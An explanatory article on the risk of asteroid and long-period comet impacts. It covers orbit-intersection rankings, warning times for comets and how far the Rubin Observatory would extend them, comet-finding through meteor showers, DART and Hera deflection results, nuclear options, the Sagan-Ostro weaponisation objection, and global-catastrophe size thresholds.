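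Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues used a minimum orbit intersection distance (MOID) of 0.01 au, about 1.5 million km or four times the distance to the Moon, as a cautious limit. At the start, 40 of the objects were below it. For the first 500 years, the number below the limit can be predicted to within about one object. After 1,000 years, the sample orbits differ much more, and the number could be anywhere from 26 to 72. Because orbits drift in and out of the zone, almost 150 different objects spend some time there. The researchers could rule out an impact for the full thousand years for more than half of the objects, because their MOIDs never fall below the limit.

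For the rest, predictions depend on how long the timing stays known. The team treated it as lost once the standard deviation of the sample positions exceeded 10 degrees of the orbit. For the 40 objects already near Earth's orbit, this typically takes at least 200 years, and in some cases thousands. One of the first to become unpredictable is 2003 QO104, which makes unusually slow flybys. After one such flyby in 2220, its 21 sample orbits all diverge from one another.

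A small MOID can also be harmless for centuries if the asteroid and Earth stay far apart as they move along their orbits. The orbit of 2022 AP7 will come close to Earth's within the next few hundred years, but the team expects almost no close encounters in that time because the asteroid's period, almost exactly five years, keeps it away from Earth. The same period made it hard for surveys to find.

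Once the timing is lost, the team assumes that the asteroid is equally likely to be at any stage of its lap. The chance per year that it passes within a distance d of Earth is then

chance = 2Ud / (T_E × T_A × |v_E × v_A|) × √(1 − MOID²/d²)

where U is the speed at which the two bodies approach each other, T_E and T_A are the orbital periods of Earth and the asteroid, and |v_E × v_A| is the product of their speeds and the sine of the angle between their paths. If the MOID is larger than d, the chance is zero. The team set d to the Moon's distance and averaged the result over the whole millennium, counting only the years after the timing is lost. The result was above zero for 28 objects. The table shows the five highest.

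| Asteroid | Share of the millennium with a MOID below the Moon's distance | Timing lost around | Average chance per year of passing within the Moon's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 PC1 | 98% | 2541 | 1 in 6,600 |
| Toutatis | 34% | 2516 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Dryope | 31% | 2371 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2000 GK137 | 23% | 2563 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2003 QO104 | 31% | 2308 | 1 in 26,000 |

The asteroid 1994 PC1, which is a little over 1 km wide, ranks first because its orbit stays close to Earth's. The minimum distance between the two orbits is now about 91,000 km, a quarter of the way to the Moon. Its position is predictable until a flyby in 2525, when it could pass anywhere from very close to Earth to 6 million km away.

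Live Science's *'Planet killer' asteroids pose no threat to Earth* gives 1994 PC1 a 0.00151% chance over the next millennium, but that figure is for passing within the Moon's distance, not for hitting Earth, and it is much too low. The study's own value is 0.0151% per year, or about 14% over 1,000 years. The formula supports the higher figure, giving up to 1 in 1,900 per year for this orbit once the asteroid's timing can no longer be predicted. Some of the 21 simulated paths also passed inside the Moon's distance, which would be very unlikely if the chance were only 0.00151%.

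The chance of an impact is far smaller. Allowing for its gravity, Earth is a target about 7,300 km in radius, and a circle that reaches to the Moon has about 2,700 times the area. If 1994 PC1 is equally likely to pass through any part of that circle, its chance of hitting Earth in the next thousand years is roughly 1 in 20,000, with nearly all of that risk after 2500. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that 21 sample orbits are too few to find rare impacts directly, and they intended the ranking as a guide to which asteroids need more observation.

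### No known impact, or no impact?

None of the known kilometer-scale asteroids can hit Earth in the next 100 years. This result is very secure, because astronomers have tracked most of them for many years and can predict their orbits over a century with little error. But it covers only catalogued asteroids. Sentry-II cannot calculate the orbit of an asteroid that nobody has seen, so even one on a collision course would be missing from the risk list.

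ATLAS discovered 2024 YR4 in late December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. It had approached from the direction of the Sun. Surveys have missed few large asteroids but many small ones, so the forecast that no known object will hit Earth this century nearly rules out an impact by an ordinary asteroid 10 km wide. The forecast gives less assurance about asteroids 1 km wide, does not come close to ruling out an impact by one 140 m wide, and gives almost no information about long-period comets.

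## How much warning would a long-period comet give?

Long-period comets return so rarely that astronomers usually see each one on only one pass by the Sun. Comet C/1983 H1 takes about 963 years to orbit the Sun and spends only five or six of those years within 10 au, roughly Saturn's distance. For most of the rest, it is too far away to see. In *LSST*, a summary of how the Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey could find such comets, Küppers (2026) notes that astronomers have seen only one known long-period comet, 153P/Ikeya-Zhang, at more than one perihelion.

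Any warning therefore begins when a telescope detects the incoming comet, which usually happens late. In *How much earlier would LSST have discovered currently known long-period comets?*, Inno, Scuderi and colleagues (2024) studied the 1,133 then-known comets that had long periods or were moving too fast to return. Astronomers had discovered about 85% of them within a year before or after perihelion, and fewer than 1% at least five years ahead. They had found 72 of the comets only after they had rounded the Sun.

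These intervals start at discovery. The true warning time, which starts when astronomers know that a comet will probably hit, would be shorter.

### From distance to time

The distance at which astronomers discover a comet largely determines how long it will take to arrive. A long-period comet moves at almost exactly the speed needed to escape the Sun, which is 42.1/√r km/s at a distance of r au. Part of that motion is sideways. What remains brings the comet closer at 42.1 × √(r − q) / r km/s, where q is its perihelion distance in au. Adding up the time over the whole approach gives

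time to perihelion ≈ 0.075 × (r + 2q) × √(r − q) years

For a comet with its perihelion at Earth's distance from the Sun, q is 1.

| Distance from the Sun at discovery (au) | Speed there (km/s) | Time to perihelion (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 13 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 8 | 12.9 |

Doubling the discovery distance more than doubles the time, because a comet falls more slowly when it is far from the Sun.

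A comet whose path takes it inside Earth's orbit can hit Earth before or after perihelion. From 5 au, the time to impact ranges from about 9 months, for a comet that falls almost straight toward the Sun and hits on the way in, to about 13 months. Hemmelgarn and colleagues give a maximum of two years for discovery at around 5 au, but by the formula, two years requires discovery at about 8 au, and one year is a better figure for 5 au.

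### Cases from two weeks to sixteen years

Astronomers discovered the comet C/1983 H1 on 27 April 1983, and on 11 May it passed 0.0312 au from Earth, about 12 times as far as the Moon, according to Martinez, Boice and Huebner in *Warning times for potentially hazardous long-period comets*. Its nucleus has an absolute magnitude of 14.9, which implies a width of about 7 km if its albedo is 0.04 and nearly 10 km if it is 0.02. If the comet had been on a collision course, people would have had two weeks to prepare for an impact by a body not much smaller than the Chicxulub asteroid. A modern survey that reaches magnitude 22 could detect the same nucleus at about 5 au, roughly a year before perihelion.

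Modern surveys still miss some comets until late. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022) cites Comet NEOWISE, which astronomers discovered in 2020 with about four months' notice. In August 2023 an amateur, Hideo Nishimura, discovered a comet with a digital camera when it was only about 1 au from the Sun. It was low on the horizon, and the surveys' software had missed it. Astronomers then found it in Pan-STARRS images from January, when it was 4 au from the Sun. If a comet on a collision course went unnoticed until it was 1 au from the Sun, it could hit Earth with no warning.

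Astronomers had more warning of C/2013 A1 (Siding Spring). They discovered it in January 2013, when it was more than 7 au from the Sun and already giving off gas and dust. It passed Mars about 22 months later, at just over a third of the Earth-Moon distance.

The giant comet C/2014 UN271 (Bernardinelli-Bernstein) is the extreme case, at 137 ± 15 km wide (*Analysis of Low ΔV Spacecraft Missions to Oort Cloud Comet C/2014 UN271* (2022)). It will reach perihelion in January 2031 at about 11 au from the Sun, outside Saturn's orbit, so it cannot hit Earth on this pass. The earliest images in which its discoverers found it date from 2014, when it was 29 au away. The formula gives 16 years from there to perihelion, which matches the dates. But the discoverers found it by searching archived images and did not announce it until 2021, when seven of those 16 years had passed and it was about 20 au from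 the Sun (*A LOOK at Outbursts of Comet C/2014 UN271 (Bernardinelli-Bernstein) Near 20 au* (2022)).

Few comets are visible as far out as C/2014 UN271, which was seen at 29 au. A bare comet 10 km wide with the same kind of surface would reflect nearly 190 times less light, so it would have to come within about 8 au of the Sun to look as bright. That would leave about two years of warning.

### How much earlier could Rubin find them?

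A comet is hardest to find if it gives off no gas or dust until it is close to the Sun. Hemmelgarn and colleagues calculate that a bare nucleus with an H of 14, about 9 km wide if its albedo is 0.05, reaches magnitude 22 at 6.2 au, 1.4 years before perihelion. Rubin can detect objects as faint as magnitude 24.5 in good conditions, so it could find the same nucleus at about 10.7 au, 2.9 years before perihelion. This would roughly double the warning time for an inactive comet close to extinction scale.

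Most comets brighten sooner because escaping gas carries off dust, which reflects sunlight. Water ice starts turning to gas at around 5 au, but other ices do so much farther out. Astronomers have seen at least three incoming comets active beyond 20 au. Snodgrass, Mazzotta Epifani and colleagues (2025) report in *Considerations on the process of target selection for the Comet Interceptor mission* that such observations are still rare even at 10 au. Comet Interceptor is a European spacecraft that will wait in space for a suitable comet to visit, so its planners need to know how early astronomers could find one.

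To estimate Rubin's effect, Inno and colleagues imagined that a similar survey had already been running for ten years when each known comet reached perihelion. They calculated the comet's position and brightness month by month over that decade, using the formula

T = M1 + 5 log₁₀ Δ + k₁ log₁₀ r

where T is the comet's total magnitude, including its cloud of gas and dust, Δ is its distance from Earth, and r is its distance from the Sun. M1 is the total magnitude the comet would have at 1 au from both, and k₁ describes how quickly it brightens as it approaches the Sun. The team counted a comet as found once it was brighter than magnitude 24.5, high enough in the sky over Chile and moving fast enough for Rubin's software to notice.

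The simulated Rubin survey found 40 to 45% of the comets at least five years before perihelion, while real observers found fewer than 1% that early. It found about 84% at least a year ahead, compared with at most about 15% in reality. About 10% of the comets never came into view from the southern site, so Rubin would need help from northern telescopes.

The results were less encouraging for comets that pass near Earth's orbit. The team selected 98 comets of known brightness that came within 1.2 au of the Sun and crossed the plane of Earth's orbit at points suitable for a spacecraft visit. Based on brightness alone, the survey would have found only 24 of them five years ahead. The number is probably low because the known comets near Earth's orbit include more faint ones, since astronomers have discovered many small comets only when they came close. For C/2023 V5 (Leonard), a faint comet in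 this group, even Rubin would have added only a few months of warning.

Inno and colleagues stress that their study is not a forecast. Past surveys missed faint comets, so the known ones are probably brighter than average, which would make Rubin look better at finding comets than it is. The brightness formula may make Rubin look worse, because the comets were about one magnitude brighter at discovery than the formula predicted. Rubin may also have trouble recognizing faint, spread-out dust. When the team set the limit at magnitude 24 instead of 24.5, the survey found about a third of the comets a year later. *Horizons-CometScout* (Serio, Inno and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that adds artificial comets to simulated Rubin images to test how well software can measure such fuzzy objects.

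In a simulation for the Comet Interceptor proposal, Küppers finds that Rubin raises the median time from discovery to perihelion to four to six years for comets with perihelia inside 2 au. By the distance formula, Rubin would have to find a typical comet with a perihelion of 1 au when it is about 13 to 18 au from the Sun. A bare nucleus 9 km wide would be too faint for Rubin at that distance, so the estimate depends on comets being active, unusually large or both.

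The Rubin Observatory itself is more optimistic, estimating that it could have given eight years' warning of Comet Hyakutake, which is about 3 km wide and passed 0.10 au from Earth in 1996. Eight years before perihelion, the comet would have been about 22 au from the Sun, farther out than Uranus. Its bare nucleus would have been more than 100 times too faint for Rubin to see, so the estimate is right only if a thick cloud of dust already surrounded it. That is possible, but planners can't safely assume it.

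There is little real data from Rubin to check these estimates against. *Tails, Trails, and Transients* (2026) notes that the telescope's main camera has been taking data since April 2025 but that astronomers have seen few of its comet images. *The Rubin Observatory Finds Its First Dwarf Planet Candidate* (Gough, 2026) reports that Rubin discovered a distant object, possibly a dwarf planet, up to 1,500 km wide before its ten-year survey began. A comet a few kilometers wide is much harder to find. The longest warnings also require years of observing. The survey started in mid-2026, so it can give at most two and a half years' notice of a comet that arrives at the end of 2028.

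### Can meteor showers point to unseen comets?

Some comets leave evidence of their orbits long before they return. Each time a comet nears the Sun, gas carries small grains off its surface. The grains follow almost the same orbit as the comet and gradually spread out along it. If Earth crosses this stream, the grains burn up in the atmosphere as a meteor shower. Cameras at several sites can record a meteor's speed and direction, and astronomers use these to calculate the grain's orbit.

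The method suits the search for dangerous comets because a meteor stream that crosses Earth's orbit usually comes from a comet that passes close to that orbit. Hemmelgarn and colleagues report that camera networks have measured about 3 million meteor orbits since 2010. A recent catalogue describes 513 showers. About half come from long-period comets, but astronomers have identified a known or suspected parent comet for only 17 of that half. The other 240 or so may lead astronomers to comets that nobody has seen.

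Hemmelgarn and colleagues tested the method on the 17 showers with proposed parent comets. For each shower, they created 360,000 artificial comets with orbits that varied as much as those of the observed meteors. They kept those with periods of 200 to 4,000 years and a brightness between magnitudes 22 and 25, too faint for most current surveys but bright enough for a deeper search to detect. Then they plotted the artificial comets on the sky for a date when the real comet was approaching, drew a curve through the middle of them and measured how far the real comet was from it.

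On average, the comet was 1.5 degrees from the curve, about three times the width of the full Moon. This average excludes C/2015 D4, which was nearly 14 degrees away and may not be its shower's parent. The parents of four other showers are also uncertain. In another test, the method correctly pointed to Comet Nishimura's position in January 2023, seven months before its discovery.

A search along the curve can also find fainter comets than an ordinary survey can. Astronomers can take many images, shift each one to follow the comet's expected motion and add them together, so that a faint comet shows up as a point. If they didn't know the motion, they would have to try a huge number of speeds and directions. The meteor orbits rule out more than 92% of these combinations, which makes the search about ten times faster.

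Hemmelgarn and colleagues then calculated how much earlier astronomers could have discovered the comets by searching to magnitude 25. The table compares this with the warning from a survey reaching only magnitude 22, calculated from the distance formula. The widths assume an albedo of 0.05, and the times in the last column are for bare nuclei with perihelia at 1 au.

| Absolute magnitude (H) of the nucleus | Width (km) | Added warning in the study (years) | Notice from a magnitude 22 survey (years) |
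|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 12.6 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 24 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 17 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The third column overstates what the method would add today. The study measured the gain from the date when observers discovered each comet. They found 15 of the 17 before 2000, some as long ago as the 1840s, when people usually noticed comets only near the Sun. The figures are therefore close to the total time from when a comet reaches magnitude 25 to its perihelion. Compared with a survey that reaches magnitude 22, the gain for a comet 9 km wide is about two years, not 3.3. Compared with Rubin, the gain would be a few months, unless astronomers combined images to look deeper than magnitude 25. The study also equates an H of 17 with a width of about 1 km, but the usual formula gives more than twice that.

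A shower shows the comet's path but not where the comet is along it, which is the biggest practical problem. In the tests, the team knew when each comet had approached and searched the sky for that date. In a real search, the comet might not return for centuries. Suppose 240 unseen parents have periods averaging 1,000 years, and each is bright enough to find for the last 3.3 years of its approach. On average, fewer than one would be within range at any given time, so astronomers would have to keep searching all the paths year after year.

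The method also works only for comets with periods of up to about 4,000 years. Longer orbits spread the grains too thinly to produce a noticeable shower, and a comet on its first visit has not yet left a stream near Earth's orbit. Hemmelgarn and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 comets could strike Earth on their next pass and that about 200 of them have short enough periods. These can't be counts of expected impacts, because 200 impacts within 4,000 years would mean one every 20 years on average.

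The share of one in five is more believable. Snodgrass and colleagues list comets that crossed the plane of Earth's orbit at roughly Earth's distance from the Sun. Of the 92 whose original orbits they could classify, 35 had periods shorter than about 11,000 years. The share with periods under 4,000 years must be smaller, so meteor showers could give no clue to most long-period comets that come near Earth.

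### Why discovery is not yet a prediction

A comet's calculated orbit is uncertain soon after discovery because astronomers have observed only a short stretch of its path. C/2013 A1 is the best-studied example. CNEOS's *Comet 2013 A1 (Siding Spring) will make a very close approach* put its chance of hitting Mars at less than 1 in 600, with the orbit still quite uncertain. By mid-April 2013, new observations had lowered the estimate to about 1 in 120,000, according to *Comet to make close flyby of Red Planet in October 2014* (2013).

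*Trajectory analysis for the nucleus and dust of comet C/2013 A1* (Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues, 2014) ruled out a collision seven months before the flyby. The table compares successive predictions with the final distance from *High precision comet trajectory estimates* (Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues, 2015). The margins are three standard deviations.

| Date of calculation | Distance from Mars (km) |
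|---|---|
| Early 2013 | 50,000–60,000 |
| April 2013 | 110,000 |
| March 2014 | 134,680 ± 4,520 |
| October 2014, before the flyby | 140,751 ± 525 |
| After the flyby | 140,497 ± 12 |

The true distance was well outside the margin given in March 2014. The comet also passed Mars in a slightly different direction from the one predicted, so the error in its position was even larger than it appears from the table: about 7,600 km, based on the two papers' coordinates. Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so an error that large could turn a predicted hit on the center of Earth into a near miss. The comparison is rough, because telescopes on Earth would have a better view of a comet coming toward them.

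Jets of escaping gas, which push a comet like a weak rocket engine, caused part of the error. Astronomers usually describe the acceleration as

a = g(r) × (A₁, A₂, A₃)

where A₁ is the push away from the Sun, A₂ the push along the orbit and A₃ the push out of the orbit's plane. The factor g(r) equals 1 at Earth's distance from the Sun and falls quickly farther out. For comets like C/2013 A1, A₁ is typically about 10⁻⁸ au per day squared, or 1.5 km per day squared. If a comet felt that push for 100 days, it would move about 7,500 km off course. The actual shift would be smaller, because the jets weaken with distance.

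In March 2014 the jets were still too weak to measure, so Farnocchia and colleagues calculated the comet's path for a range of jet strengths. Its position at the flyby was uncertain by about 4,800 km (three standard deviations) with no jets and about 5,000 km with typical jets. With the strongest jets known from similar comets, 100 times more powerful than typical ones, the uncertainty grew to 175,000 km, or 27 times Earth's radius. Even then the comet could not hit Mars, but a comet headed for Earth with the same uncertainty could easily miss. The team calculated that observations would reveal the strongest jets only about 90 days before the flyby, and typical ones only a couple of weeks before.

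The cloud around a comet also makes it hard to measure where the nucleus is. More dust lies on the side facing away from the Sun, so the brightest region can be offset from the nucleus. Some reported positions for C/2013 A1 were wrong by as much as 5 arcseconds, or about 3,600 km for a comet 1 au away. From late March to late May 2014, the comet was too close to the Sun in the sky to observe. When observations resumed, the calculated path kept shifting by more than the stated errors allowed, and the team had to remeasure more than 200 images.

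By early October, the team had two possible solutions for the comet's orbit. One assumed that the jets did not push the comet out of its orbital plane, a common simplification, and the other allowed for such a push. The team thought the simpler solution was more likely. On 7 October, twelve days before the flyby, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars photographed the comet and showed that the simpler solution was wrong. After the flyby, even the better solution no longer fitted. The team could match all the observations only with a model of a spinning nucleus with two jets, one of which had turned into shadow and shut off around the time of the flyby.

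The choice of data also mattered. *Comet C/2013 A1 Siding Spring* (2014) calculated the flyby distance in three ways, all without jets, and got results between 139,840 and 140,300 km. Some of the results differed by more than their error margins. Adding jets made the uncertainty much larger.

A longer run of observations greatly improves predictions while a comet is still far from the Sun. By late 2021, astronomers had positions for C/2014 UN271 going back to 2014, so *The influence of individual stars on the long-term dynamics of comets* (2021) could predict its perihelion distance nine years ahead to within about 16,000 km, and the time to within 26 minutes. That is not precise enough to confirm a collision with Earth, which moves about 47,000 km in 26 minutes. Unlike C/2014 UN271, a comet on its way to Earth would also come close enough to the Sun for water ice to drive strong jets, which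 would make its path harder to predict.

Early detection by Rubin would give astronomers more time to refine their estimate of the orbit, but it would not remove the late uncertainty from jets. *Orbital Deflection of Comets by Directed Energy* (2019) suggests that astronomers might discover a future Earth-bound comet about three years before impact and confirm the impact a year later. A serious alarm by then is plausible, since a few months of observations reduced the estimated chance of C/2013 A1 hitting Mars to almost nothing. But confirming a hit requires much greater precision than ruling one out, and the experience with C/2013 A1 suggests that some doubt could remain until the last few months. The comet might also break up, which astronomers generally can't predict. Anyone preparing for an impact would probably have to start before it was certain.

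### Dark bodies and interstellar objects

Some objects from the Oort cloud may be rocky asteroids with little or no ice. They would follow the same kind of orbit as long-period comets but never form a bright cloud of gas and dust, so surveys would find them later. *Eight billion asteroids in the Oort cloud* (2014) estimates that one wider than 500 m hits Earth only about once in a billion years.

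Interstellar objects come from other planetary systems and move too fast for the Sun to hold them. Astronomers had identified three by late 2025: 1I/'Oumuamua, 2I/Borisov and 3I/ATLAS. Snodgrass and colleagues report that this speed allowed astronomers to confirm the first as interstellar after about two weeks of observations, and each of the others after only a few nights. It also shortens the warning. An object that enters the solar system at 30 km/s would take about seven months to get from 5 au to a perihelion at Earth's distance from the Sun, compared with nearly 13 months for a long-period comet.

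## Could people prevent a strike or survive one?

With a few decades of warning, people could probably deflect an asteroid 150 m wide using a method NASA has already tested. The same method would be nearly useless against one 10 km wide, and nobody has shown that anything else would work. If deflection failed, survival would depend largely on how much food people had stored or could produce without sunlight.

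### What does warning time buy?

Earth moves its own width along its orbit in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives a few minutes early or late will miss. The usual plan is therefore to speed the asteroid up or slow it down slightly and let the change build up. A push of Δv along a roughly circular orbit changes the period by a fraction 3Δv/v, where v is the orbital speed. Every lap adds the same delay, so

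shift ≈ 3 × Δv × t

where t is the time between the push and the expected impact. The direction is the opposite of what one might expect. As *Parameter-space study of kinetic-impactor mission design* (2017) explains, an asteroid that gets a push forward runs ahead at first, but its orbit is now longer and it soon falls behind.

NASA tested this kind of push on 26 September 2022, when its 580 kg DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos at 6.1 km/s. Dimorphos is about 150 m wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos by 33 minutes, which corresponds to a speed change of 2.6 mm/s, according to Nugent and colleagues. According to the formula, an asteroid of that size heading for Earth would take about 26 years to shift by one Earth radius (6,371 km) after the same push.

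A shift of one Earth radius is roughly the minimum needed, because Earth's gravity pulls in bodies that would otherwise just miss, and only the part of the shift that lies across the asteroid's line of approach helps. The push needed also depends on the orbit. *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (Lu, 2019) reports that some asteroids need about ten times as much of a push as others for the same warning time. The 26 years is therefore a typical figure for comparing sizes, and a real mission would need its own calculation.

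### What did DART do to its target?

The rock that DART blasted off Dimorphos acted like rocket exhaust, giving the asteroid an extra push. Researchers measure this effect with the momentum enhancement factor, β, which is roughly the momentum the asteroid gained divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. A β of 1 means the debris added nothing, while a β above 2 means it added more momentum than the spacecraft did.

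Calculating β requires the mass of Dimorphos, which nobody had measured directly. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives a range for β, from 2.2 if Dimorphos has a density of 1,500 kg per cubic metre to 4.9 if the density is 3,300. Many accounts used the paper's middle value of 3.6, which assumes that Dimorphos is as dense as Didymos.

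Newer work favours the low end. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, built a computer model of the debris and adjusted it until it matched images from the Hubble Space Telescope and from a small Italian spacecraft that flew past minutes after the impact. Adding up the momentum of the simulated debris gave a β of 2.13 ± 0.19. Combined with the measured change in the orbit, that implies a density of about 1,435 kg per cubic metre and, for a body 151 m wide, a mass of roughly 2.6 billion kg. *New Post-DART Collision Period for the Didymos System* (2023) gives an earlier estimate of 4 to 5 billion kg. DART seems to have moved Dimorphos so far partly because Dimorphos is light, so the result is less encouraging for deflecting denser asteroids.

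The debris that supplied most of the extra push differed somewhat from the debris that made the impact look spectacular. In a typical run of the model, pieces that left faster than 1 m/s made up 4% of the ejected mass but supplied 71% of the extra push. The extra push would probably be weaker on a large asteroid, because more of the debris would fall back. Debris must leave at about 6 m/s to escape from a rocky body 10 km wide.

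The European spacecraft Hera has now reached Didymos and Dimorphos. YubaNet's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026), a reprinted ESA release, reports that DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid. The rest of the surface looks much as it did in 2022. Dimorphos used to keep the same face toward Didymos, but it now tumbles, and hundreds of boulders are moving around the two asteroids. The first images show details only down to about 3 m, and according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026), they show no major change to Didymos.

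A crater that large from a 580 kg spacecraft suggests that Dimorphos is very weak. A much harder blow might break up such an asteroid instead of deflecting it, and some of the pieces could still hit Earth. Hera is due to move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027 (Greenwood (2026), *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*). One aim is to study the interior of Dimorphos. Hera's measurement of the asteroid's mass will test the density that Song and colleagues predict.

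### Could the same method stop a larger asteroid?

A given push changes an asteroid's speed in inverse proportion to its mass, and for asteroids of the same density, mass rises with the cube of width. An asteroid 1 km wide has about 300 times the mass of one 150 m wide, and one 10 km wide has about 300,000 times the mass. The table shows the effect of DART's push on asteroids as dense as Dimorphos. The last two columns give the number of such pushes needed to shift each asteroid by one Earth radius.

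| Width | Speed change from one DART | Time to shift by one Earth radius | DARTs needed with 10 years left | DARTs needed with 100 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 2.6 mm/s | 26 years | 3 | 1 |
| 1 km | 0.009 mm/s | 7,700 years | 770 | 77 |
| 10 km | 0.000009 mm/s | 7.7 million years | 770,000 | 77,000 |

The one real measurement to compare with this scaling comes from DART, whose push also moved Didymos and Dimorphos as a pair because gravity holds them together. *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection* (2026) found that the pair slowed along its orbit around the Sun by 11.7 ± 1.3 micrometres per second. According to NASA, this changed its 770-day period by a fraction of a second. With that change in speed, the pair would take nearly 6,000 years to shift by one Earth radius. Didymos is 730 m wide, and scaling by width alone predicts about twice the measured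 change, mostly because Didymos is much denser than Dimorphos. The table is therefore probably too optimistic for ordinary rocky asteroids.

A heavier spacecraft would push an asteroid harder than DART did, and several could hit the same asteroid. With a century of warning, deflecting a 1 km asteroid would take about 45 tonnes of spacecraft at DART's speed, which is ambitious but imaginable. A 10 km asteroid would take about 45,000 tonnes, roughly a hundred times the mass of the International Space Station, and all of it would have to leave Earth orbit.

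Hera's mission manager, Ian Carnelli, recalled the impact of 66 million years ago and said that "humanity is validating how to prevent such an event from happening again." That is a fair description of DART and Hera for an asteroid the size of Dimorphos, but DART is not evidence that anyone could have moved the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which was several hundred thousand times heavier.

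### What about a comet seen two or ten years out?

An incoming comet will not complete another orbit before impact, so a delay cannot build up over repeated orbits. Early action still helps a great deal, because the shift caused by a small push far from the Sun grows as the comet falls inward. Ten years before impact, changing the comet's speed along its path by about 7 mm/s is enough to shift it by one Earth radius, but with two years left the change has to be about 7 cm/s.

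For a comet 10 km wide with a density of 600 kg per cubic metre, that means about 330,000 DARTs at ten years and more than 3 million at two. A spacecraft would hit a comet several times faster than DART hit Dimorphos, which would cut both numbers several-fold, but that would still be far too many to launch. Both numbers also apply only if the push comes on the day of discovery. At ten years out the comet would be about 25 au from the Sun, beyond Uranus, and at two years it would be at about 8 au. Engineers would need years to build the spacecraft, which would then need more years to reach the comet.

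The comet's jets can also leave its predicted position uncertain by more than Earth's radius until the last few months, so a small push could turn a miss into a hit. To be safe, a deflection would have to be larger than the uncertainty.

*Orbital Deflection of Comets by Directed Energy* proposes heating a comet's surface with a powerful laser, so that the escaping gas pushes the comet aside. In its scenario, the laser starts heating the comet two years before impact, but no laser powerful enough exists in space. The paper maintains that no other proposed method can reliably deflect long-period comets. This claim favours its own proposal, but it agrees with the numbers above.

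### Would nuclear explosives work?

Nuclear explosives carry far more energy for their weight than any moving spacecraft. DART's kinetic energy was less than that of 3 tonnes of TNT, while a single large warhead can release as much energy as a million tonnes. In the most studied plan, the device explodes near the asteroid without touching it. Radiation vaporizes a thin layer of the surface, and the asteroid recoils as the vapor flies off. If there is too little time for that, an explosion at or below the surface might break the asteroid into pieces and scatter them widely enough for most to miss Earth.

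In 2010 the US National Research Council judged nuclear explosions to be the only practical means then available against asteroids over 1 km wide. Nobody has tried one on an asteroid. A 10 km asteroid would need about a thousand times the push of a 1 km one, from one explosion or many, and the effect would depend on the asteroid's surface and interior. Breaking up a 10 km asteroid would also be risky, because a piece a tenth as wide would still be 1 km across and could do worldwide harm. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in space, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibits stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, so governments would need an exception or would have to ignore the treaties in an emergency.

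With a century of warning, a large program of nuclear deflection might divert even an extinction-scale asteroid, because its speed would need to change by less than 1 mm/s. But this is an extrapolation from calculations, and there would hardly be time to try with a long-period comet.

### Is the power to deflect also a power to aim?

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro objected in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it. For each asteroid that hits Earth, about 2,700 pass closer than the Moon, so someone looking for a weapon would have many more to choose from than would hit Earth naturally. Sagan and Ostro concluded that building a deflection system in advance could be more dangerous than going without one.

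The philosopher Toby Ord takes the objection seriously in *The Precipice*. The EA Forum's list of his recommendations includes research on deflecting asteroids and comets over 1 km wide, but perhaps only by methods that nobody could use as a weapon, such as those that change an object's path without controlling it accurately. This restriction is sensible because almost any large enough change will make an asteroid miss Earth, but only a particular change will make it hit.

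That difference is also the best reply to Sagan and Ostro. Moving a 150 m asteroid by the Moon's distance within 26 years would take about 60 DARTs, and the attacker would then have to correct its path repeatedly to hit Earth at all, let alone a chosen country. The result of each push would be hard to predict, because computer simulations and laboratory experiments put β anywhere from about 1 to 6. Other countries would have years to notice and could use the same technology to push the asteroid away. A government that wanted to destroy a city already has faster and more accurate weapons.

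These replies work well against an ordinary military use. They are weaker against a group that wants to kill as many people as possible and does not care where the asteroid lands. They also do not cover accidents, such as a deflection that stops halfway, which could move the impact from one country to another.

The strength of the objection also depends on the type of body. Surveys have found no large asteroid on course to hit Earth in the next century, and if they did find one, there would probably be decades to build a deflection system. Waiting therefore adds little risk. A long-period comet would not leave time to build one, so it is the strongest case for keeping a system ready, but it is also the threat that such a system would be least able to stop. For large bodies, it seems better to study deflection and keep searching the sky than to keep a powerful system ready in space.

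### Would a kilometre-scale strike kill a quarter of humanity?

The figure of a quarter comes from NASA's 1992 Spaceguard report, which defined a global catastrophe as an impact that would kill at least that share of the world's population. Clark Chapman and David Morrison used the same definition in a 1994 paper in *Nature*. Both publications then estimated how large a body would have to be to kill that many people.

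Chapman and Morrison's estimate of how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe rests on a chain of assumptions. The impact throws up enough fine dust to dim the Sun around the world, the cold and dark destroy about a year's harvest, food reserves run short, and more than a quarter of people die, mostly from hunger and the disorder that follows. Each step was uncertain, so they put the threshold anywhere from about 0.6 to 5 km, most likely 1.5 to 2 km. By their estimate, an asteroid 1 km wide would probably not cause a global catastrophe.

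Mani and colleagues reproduce a NASA scale with similar limits. On that scale, an asteroid 600 m wide is below the threshold for global catastrophe, one 1 km wide could cause a global catastrophe, and one 5 km wide is clearly above the threshold.

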